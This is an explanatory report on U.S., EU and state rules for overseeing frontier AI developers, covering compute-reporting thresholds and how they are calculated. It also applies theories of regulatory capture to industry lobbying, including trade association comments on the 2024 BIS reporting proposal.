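# Industry influence over compute reporting and frontier AI oversight rules

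## What the rules require and who makes them

Frontier AI oversight rules are the laws, orders and agreements through which governments try to find out what the developers of the most capable AI models are doing and, in a few cases, to limit it. The first major U.S. rule came in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large training runs. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. Companies lobbied on nearly all of these rules, and governments narrowed, delayed or revoked many of them. It is hard to establish whether the lobbying caused these changes, partly because much depends on technical choices about what a rule measures and what kind of legal instrument contains it.

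Most of the duties involve disclosure. Biden's order called for compute reporting, in which companies notify the government of large training runs and large computing clusters. The state laws require documents instead. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies some means of checking the results. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework. According to the National Law Review, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents within 15 days. The enacted text (LegiScan, *CA SB53*) exempts incident reports and the internal risk assessments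 from the state's public records law. California law does not yet set a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the total with one product:

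training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

The estimate for a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^26 in California and New York and 10^25 in the European Union, so this model is just under the state threshold and at nine times the European one. A developer who planned to train the same model on 17 trillion tokens would reach 1.02 × 10^26 operations, but could get under the state threshold by dropping about 2 percent of the data.

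In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring quarterly reports on any training run above 10^26 operations, and on any cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, the requirement would have applied to planned runs and clusters as well as actual ones. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of that speed, so about a month is more realistic.

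### Why compute, and what is wrong with it

Governments would prefer to measure danger directly, but nobody has a dependable way to do that before a model exists. A developer can, however, calculate a training run's compute while still planning it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that a high compute threshold does not burden the rest of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year.

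*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, since compute only roughly predicts a model's capabilities, and capabilities only roughly predict harm. The proxy gets worse as training becomes more efficient. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 8 × 10^25 and falls outside the American rules, though it is just as capable. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. A small model with 10^11 parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold, though it may have gained many of the large model's capabilities. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26 operations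 with models that are nowhere near the frontier.

These objections apply to relying on compute alone, which most of its defenders don't propose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* would use compute to select models for closer examination, never to decide whether a model is acceptable. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise treat the threshold as an initial filter. They also consider alternatives, including capability tests, risk estimates, and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better methods. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself, as well as the number, when it stops working. This seems right, but someone must then have the power to make the change,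 which gives companies a reason to care who holds it.

Companies have an immediate reason to care about the choice of measure, because it determines which of them the rules cover. A start-up with $40 million in revenue might spend its investors' money on one run of 2 × 10^26 operations, while a software company with $5 billion in revenue might distill other people's models and never exceed 5 × 10^25. A compute threshold would cover only the start-up, and a revenue threshold only the software company. California and New York require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue before a company counts as a "large" frontier developer, so neither firm would bear the heaviest duties, though the start-up would still owe the lighter ones. New York's legislature had first passed a different test, annual spending on compute above $100 million, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act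 vs. SB 53* says could have covered more companies.

A threshold based on cost depends on market prices, so the same work can fall below it when cloud prices drop. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined compute with training cost. For some models adapted from a larger one, it set the threshold at $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Companies are aware of how much the choice of threshold matters. A California Assembly committee analysis lists a rise in SB 53's revenue threshold, from $100 million to $500 million, among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

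### Four kinds of legal instrument

A voluntary commitment is the easiest to undo, because a company can simply stop honoring it. The latest example is the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. As Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

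An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It takes effect quickly and needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it with a signature, as Donald Trump did with Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. An order also cannot create powers that Congress never granted, so Biden's compute reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government survey industries important to national defense.

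An agency rule lasts longer because it is slow to make. Under notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, and anyone may send in written comments by a deadline. The agency must consider them and answer the important ones when it issues the final text, or a court may strike the rule down. Repealing a final rule normally means going through the whole procedure again. A proposed rule has none of this protection. BIS published its compute reporting proposal on September 9, 2024 and took comments until October 11, less than four weeks before a presidential election. No final rule followed. (The procedure has a side benefit for anyone studying influence, which is that the comments are usually public.)

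A statute is the hardest kind of rule to remove because repeal takes another vote of the legislature, although a court can strike down a state law and Congress can preempt it. Statutes can also be slow to take effect. California bills usually take effect the following January, and Moses notes that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote or some special vehicle. A statute may also leave much of its substance to an agency. New York's RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, while California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes.

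A rule can put strong pressure on companies even if it is easy to revoke. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gave the government no authority to block a launch. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was describing the result as a de facto licensing system. Trump could still end it at any time.

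### Who takes part

Developers have the most at stake, but their interests differ. A company that already has safety staff can absorb a reporting duty that would strain a smaller rival, and a company that publishes its models openly has different concerns from one that rents access to them. For example, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September large companies had read the unpublished review framework under the June order, while most open-source developers had not. A coalition from left and right was asking the White House to publish it.

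Chip makers sell the hardware that compute rules count, so limits on training also limit their market. Nvidia signed the September accord alongside five companies that build models. Investors own shares in developers that rules already cover and in start-ups that may grow large enough to be covered. Trade associations lobby for many companies at once, which lets a member oppose a bill without attaching its name.

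AI safety organizations and civil society groups are usually on the other side. The safety organizations worry most about catastrophic accidents and misuse, while the civil society groups have wider concerns such as privacy, labor and consumer protection. Universities supply much of the expertise and also have a stake in the rules because they train models too. The RAISE Act exempts their research.

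People move between these groups. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 California report and helped write *Trust but Verify*, whose author notes list him as now at Anthropic. The same notes list Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, another of its writers, at the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they aren't evidence that a company shaped the report, because all three worked on it before they moved.

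The officials who make and apply the federal rules work mainly in the White House and the Commerce Department. Commerce houses BIS and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The White House has also had a task force since October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. One of its first acts was to tell the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In Europe, the European Commission supervises the largest models.

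### The main rules, October 2023 to December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but only California's is in effect. The other two take effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026).

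Proposals for stricter rules are increasing. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations for mandatory standards and emergency shutdown powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue them with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In Congress, three bills would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

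| Date | Rule | Content | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Compute reporting for large training runs and clusters | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Bommasani and colleagues |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | In force; duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Rijo |
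| September 2024 | BIS reporting rule | Quarterly reports on runs above 10^26 operations and on large clusters | Proposal only; no final rule | Inside Government Contracts |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety testing, shutdown capability, annual outside audits | Newsom vetoed it | Moses |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In effect since January 1, 2026 | National Law Review |
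| December 2025 | US executive order on state AI laws | Litigation task force and funding pressure against state laws | Active; California's laws are among the targets | Moses |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, developer registration | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| June 2026 | US executive order on frontier models | Voluntary 30-day government review | Operating; framework still unpublished in mid-October | Conner |
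| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Transparency, incident reports, annual audits from 2028 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | AEI |
| 2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State-approved verifiers; registry of AI auditors | Signed; approval criteria due May 2027, registry from 2029; neither forces a developer to undergo an audit | Moses |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Safety teams, external auditors, internal controls, board review | Voluntary; first deadlines December 31, 2026 | Stan |
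| November 2026 | California recommendations | State-set standards, mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown | Not law | Governor of California |
| November–December 2026 | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills in Congress | Federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Pending; SAFE AI is a discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |

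## What would count as regulatory capture

A charge of regulatory capture needs a definition and a standard of proof. Critics often make the charge when a frontier AI rule comes out weaker after companies have lobbied on it, but lobbying is legal and ordinary, and a rule can change after lobbying for largely unrelated reasons.

### Stigler's theory

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler, an economist, treated regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.)

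Stigler argued that an industry can get four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected most industries to prefer control over entry to cash. Oil import quotas, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. Stigler treated rules that really burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

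Voters put up with this because they are poorly organized. ProMarket (2021) traces this step of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson. A few producers with a lot at stake can act together more easily than millions of consumers who know little about the issue. Frontier AI fits this description well, because a handful of companies bear the cost of a reporting rule, while everyone shares the benefit of a somewhat lower chance of an accident.

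Stigler's main evidence was the limits that every American state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads competed with trucks mainly on short hauls, so if railroads influenced the limits, states where rail hauls were long should have allowed heavier trucks, and they did. Haul length, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

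This shows that the rules matched the railroads' interests, but not what any railroad did. More convincing evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road in either case, so it is hard to see who besides the railroads benefited from the distinction.

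### Stricter definitions

Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, from taxation to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it happens when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Neither is much use for frontier AI. The broad sense covers every successful lobbying campaign, including those of AI safety groups, while the narrow sense covers almost nothing, since several companies compete at the frontier and few agencies have any power over them. The narrow sense could come to apply more. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and each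 further use costs very little.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) offers a more workable definition of capture, as regulation that industry steers, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore be able to show what the public interest required, that regulation consistently or repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favor, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

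The first is a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could defeat. "AI needs strong oversight" is too vague, but a critic could defeat "The state should learn of a serious safety incident within 15 days" by showing that such early reports are useless or cost too much. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can serve as the standard, so that capture means a departure from what the legislature intended. This standard can be used to judge how California applies SB 53, but not whether companies distorted SB 53 itself while the legislature was writing it. At the federal level, Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI statute that could serve as the standard.

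The evidence must next show that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the industry's. Finally, it must show that the industry acted, that it meant to produce the shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A motive or a boast of influence is not enough. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission would come to share the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one interested person predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture occurred.

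Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false diagnoses are the more common error. In AI policy, the risk of missing cases seems higher than usual because much of the contact between companies and officials is private. A lack of evidence that a company acted is therefore a reason to leave the question open rather than to rule out capture.

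Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, express this with a small formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the value that capture destroys. If any positive net benefit makes a rule worth having, then

- capture is weak when B − K − C > 0
- capture is strong when B − K − C < 0

Suppose a reporting rule would bring benefits worth 100 and cost 30. If companies win exemptions that cut the benefits by 50, the rule is still worth 20, and the public is better off keeping it. This is weak capture. If the exemptions cut the benefits by 80, the rule does net harm of 10, which is strong capture, and the legislature should repeal it or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. This matters because opponents of regulation, including Stigler's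 followers, have often treated any sign of capture as a reason to have no rule at all.

### Capture through information

A company can also gain influence by controlling what regulators know. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this can happen without bribes or secret meetings. Agencies must address the comments they receive, but administrative law doesn't limit how much material a participant may send. Each additional technical objection costs a well-funded company little and takes up agency staff time. As the file grows, only insiders can follow it. Wagner calls the missing limit "filter failure" and blames Congress and the courts for it.

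Information capture is a plausible worry for compute reporting, because companies know far more than officials about how they train models. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the one direct test on AI comments, found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters after controlling for comment length. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations, but weaker evidence against Wagner's argument, which is partly about the length of comments.

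Rules can also favor an industry even when officials are trying to serve the public. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where officials may have to rely on companies for information. The resulting rules can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

### Why a match does not prove capture

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. This benefited existing stations by leaving less room for competitors, and the decision became a textbook case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker later reviewed the record and found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good.

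A company's gain from a rule is not enough to show regulatory capture, because nearly every rule helps somebody. Stigler recommended inferring intent from results, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", but anyone who looks for a winner this way will find one. Some rules even help the companies they restrain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator sets minimum safety standards. In the model, a weak standard for the second company alone can backfire, but a suitable standard for both can leave both better off, because it commits each to a level of safety the other can rely on. A company might sincerely lobby for such a rule and profit from it with no loss to the public.

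When a frontier AI rule changes in the direction that companies wanted, at least five other explanations deserve a hearing.

A rule change that companies lobbied for may not be capture, because they may have had a good argument. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that smaller firms may be unable to comply once a fixed compute threshold covers them. That is a reason to change the threshold, even if lobbyists also cite it.

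Lawmakers may also have agreed with the companies before any lobbying. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most technology-specific statutes, arguing that courts can handle new technology with the general law of contracts, injuries and fraud. A legislator who holds this view will vote against an AI bill without any industry pressure. Shared ideology is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from capture, since companies can spend years cultivating it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls the result "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the industry's outlook and believe they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss demand the same proof in these cases as in others, including proof that companies set out to change the intellectual climate for their own gain.

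Companies also use the fear of losing to China as an argument, but an official who works on national security has their own reasons to share that fear. Distinguishing industry influence from independent belief would require evidence about timing, such as an official changing position after a company's briefing.

Legal caution can also narrow a bill, because a drafter who wants it to survive in court may remove the same clause that a company wants removed. Biden's reporting requirement could go no further than the Defense Production Act allowed, and state legislators know that the Justice Department may challenge their laws.

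Finally, someone other than the companies may have lobbied for the change. Universities, investors, open-source developers and other parts of government all have their own requests. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites an Axios report that Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. If a bill in either state was narrowed afterward, the immediate cause may have been pressure from the White House. Companies could still have lobbied the White House first, in which case the same questions apply to that lobbying.

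More than one of these explanations is often true. Lobbyists have the most success with legislators who already partly agree with them, and may contribute little more than the wording. The test is whether the rule would have changed as much without the company's effort, and usually nobody can be sure.

### Two opposite charges

Critics make two charges of regulatory capture against AI companies, and the two predict opposite behavior. One is that companies weaken the rules, and the other is that large companies welcome rules because these shut out smaller rivals.

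Carpenter and Moss call the first "corrosive capture". It includes lax enforcement as well as weaker rules, and preemption is a common form of it. Starting in the 1990s, for example, federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions. In AI policy, the AI Now Institute makes a version of this charge, describing a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that casts regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Its evidence includes the complete reversal of the federal government's position, which is ambiguous because a new president also took office. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, so Trump's revocation of Biden's order is a weaker candidate than a change that officials made quietly.

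The second charge, that regulation protects incumbents, is closer to Stigler's account of capture. Dickinson argues that technology-specific rules entrench incumbents, and that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Vipra and Korinek list strategic lobbying among the ways a leading developer could keep out new firms, and note that OpenAI itself called for more regulation in 2023. In May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing directly controls who can enter the market. Even a reporting duty can favor large companies, because much of its cost is fixed. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends 5 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $5 billion spends 0.04 percent.

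Defenders of regulation reply that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to entry and mostly want fewer rules. In their survey of capture across industries, Carpenter and Moss similarly think that pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. They suggest this is because all the companies in an industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others. This reason is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because its few leading companies could agree among themselves fairly easily.

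The state laws are better evidence for the reply, because the revenue tests in California and New York spare start-ups the heaviest duties and so do little to keep them out. The increase in SB 53's revenue threshold relieved mid-sized developers but not the largest ones, whose revenue was above both the old figure and the new one. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have opposed the change. The increase fits the weakening charge better, though people who make that charge usually have the largest companies in mind, not the mid-sized ones that benefited.

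Large companies may still have other advantages, such as their early look at the federal government's review framework. As that review comes to resemble licensing, the charge that regulation keeps out new competitors becomes more plausible than it was when the main rules only required documents.

A company can support duties it already meets while opposing anything stricter. Whether this counts as capture depends on what the stricter rule would have achieved, so public support for "regulation" is weak evidence either way.

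### Safety research as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a subtler version of the weakening charge, arguing that companies can use safety techniques themselves to hold off binding oversight. They draw on legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Their examples of avoidance are encryption and synthetic data, which companies can use to argue that privacy law does not apply. Their examples of ways to change a law are open-source releases, evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended).

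Critics' case for regulatory capture is strongest on evaluations. Developers have published frameworks that promise extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous when defending these voluntary promises, but call the science "nascent", too young to build a law on, when a legislature proposes binding rules. OpenAI called it nascent in a 2023 comment to the U.S. government. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the nascency of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". On the critics' account, more research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable, while legislation keeps being put off. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile helped pay for outside research on evaluations through a joint fund.

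Yew and Judge describe what the techniques *can* do for a company facing regulation. They don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people, or that companies always have a hidden motive. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, they have identified a mechanism and a motive, but have not tried to prove intent or to show that a better law would otherwise have passed.

The nascency argument may also be correct. A law that made companies pass a bad test could do harm. In the same passage of his letter, Amodei also described the benefits of pushing companies to invest in the science, which is an argument for some kind of law. He later told Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. That statement is consistent with a company wanting softer rules, but not with one whose only aim is to prevent binding rules.

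Later events give mixed support to Yew and Judge's argument. SB 53 relies on developers' own safety practices, much as they would predict. But the law also turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty, so the companies' own documents became a basis for regulation. The bills in Congress that would let a regulator block dangerous models also depend on evaluations. Yew and Judge's example for alignment is weaker. The European Parliament's archive unit described Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, as ensuring that the model follows them. The unit is an official body repeating a company's language, but it does not oversee AI developers.

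A company that sincerely thinks the science is too young should be able to say what result would make it mature enough, and should drop the objection when that result arrives. If evaluations improve and the objection stays the same, Yew and Judge's reading becomes much more likely.

### Five questions for any case

The evidence about frontier AI rules is scattered, so it helps to ask the same questions about each case. Full answers would show how much influence companies had. Calling that influence capture also requires arguing that the change left the public worse off. Google's request about open-source software in the EU AI Act, an example from Yew and Judge, shows how to apply the questions.

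1. What did firms ask for? Requests that predate the change are the most useful. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that open-source software was outside the Act's scope.
2. What access did they have? Google made this request in a public consultation. A private meeting or an early look at a draft would have been a greater advantage.
3. What changed in the text? The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses.
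4. Did the change match the request? Only in part, because the exemption does not extend to high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with certain transparency duties. An odd and specific match, like the rule about railroad stations in Texas, would be stronger evidence than a general resemblance.
5. What else could explain it? Open-source developers and nonprofit groups wanted an exemption too, and might have won it without Google.

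## What companies asked for in writing: the 2024 federal reporting rule

Public comments make it fairly easy to find out what companies wanted from the compute reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024. BIS asked for views on the reporting schedule, the handling of sensitive data and the thresholds, and trade associations, think tanks and AI safety groups sent letters. The letters are a good record of stated preferences but much weaker evidence of influence, because BIS never issued a final rule.

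### What BIS proposed

Section 4.2(a) of Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster. The order defined these models as having at least tens of billions of parameters and performing well, or being easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order also set technical thresholds that a company can apply before a model exists, and BIS based its rule on those thresholds.

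The text in the Federal Register (2024), which printed the proposal on September 11, kept the order's figures of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. It counted a cluster only if the internal links were faster than 300 gigabits per second. The link speed matters because the chips training a single model must constantly exchange results, so a building full of poorly connected machines is not much use for a frontier training run. (Models trained mainly on biological sequences have a much lower threshold in the order, 10^23 operations, and BIS left them for a separate survey.)

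A cluster exactly at the threshold needs about 12 days at full use to perform 10^26 operations, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent use (10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds). Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. Renting them for 29 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million.

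The reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. Because the act is about national defense, BIS had to justify a rule about AI safety as a survey of the defense industry. It argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether frontier models would be available to them, reliable and secure. BIS also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models, so the rule covered test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

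By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 each year, a company would have emailed BIS a list of any covered runs or clusters it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent a questionnaire, which it would write and revise itself and which held most of the substance of the reporting. The questions had to cover training plans, security, ownership of the model weights (the trained parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with no further covered activity would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop.

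Some companies had already answered a similar questionnaire. On January 26, 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at a Hoover Institution event, and companies had to provide information on their safety testing. The press release for the proposed rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the survey a "pilot". Under the new rule, a company that had answered it completely would have had to report only changes, so for the largest developers the main new requirement was regular reporting.

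### What each side asked for

All three trade associations asked for reports at most twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a general business lobby, asked for annual reports. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. SIIA (2024), an association of nearly 400 software and information companies, including AI developers, also asked for reports once or twice a year, along with a shorter questionnaire. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, instead opposed compute thresholds themselves in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*.

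AI safety groups mostly wanted BIS to collect more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) supported quarterly reports and listed dozens of further questions for BIS to ask. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry 2024) made a similar case, and Palisade Research recommended stronger requirements. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focused on who else could report and who else should see the results. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* largely endorsed the proposal as written.

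| Commenter | How often to report | What should trigger a report | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | No request | Clearer guidance; exemption from public records requests |
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | Compute, counted by a standard method | Same exemption; safer submission than email; consultation on the questionnaire |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Compute, counted by a standard method | Fewer questions; changes to those on pauses and outside evaluators |
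| Center for Data Innovation | No request | Performance instead of compute | Adjustments for open-source models |
| Center for AI Policy | Quarterly | Compute, as an interim measure | Encrypted file sharing; a clearer list of required information |
| MIRI | Quarterly, plus prompt notice of unplanned runs | Compute, with regular updates | Questions on cluster use, security and emergency shutdown |
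| Chaudhry | Quarterly, plus one week's notice of unforeseen capabilities | The order's thresholds, perhaps with a lower one for clusters | Raw red-team data; a confidential channel for workers; a chip registry |
| IAPS | Quarterly, plus extra reports when needed | No request | A voluntary channel for staff and outsiders; sharing with other bodies |

None of these letters came from a developer in its own name, so they do not show what a company such as OpenAI or Google would have asked for. An association's letter is a compromise among its members, including some that would never have had to file a report.

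The associations' letters show signs of coordination, or at least of shared advice. All three associations divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year by its upper estimate of 15 companies, got 333 hours per company and called that too low. All three also asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported. CCIA and SIIA both wanted BIS to count compute using principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. The same companies may have briefed more than one association, though the letters alone can't establish that.

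SIIA's letter contains the best clue that developers were involved. In it, SIIA asks BIS to change how the questionnaire treats "pauses" in development and the role of outside evaluators, neither of which appears in the text of the proposed rule. SIIA probably learned of these questions from members that had received the January survey. MIRI, by contrast, suggested a list of questions that BIS might ask. Companies that had been through the survey already knew what BIS was asking, which gave them an advantage even though the process was open to everyone.

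### Tailoring the rule and opposing it

None of the three trade associations asked BIS to abandon the rule or disputed BIS's reading of the Defense Production Act, although SIIA wanted the questions kept close to national defense. CCIA wrote that it "understands and appreciates" the effort, SIIA supported the order's balance between safety and competitiveness, and even the Center for Data Innovation thought that collecting data on the AI industry would help the government. LawAI, a legal think tank, judged from the comments that a court challenge was unlikely, and expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped the proposal.

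The government could have granted some of the requests while giving up almost nothing. Survey answers are already confidential under the act unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. An explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, would mostly have confirmed that protection. The objection to email was a good one, and the Center for AI Policy also wanted a more secure method. A fix like this shouldn't count as worrying industry influence.

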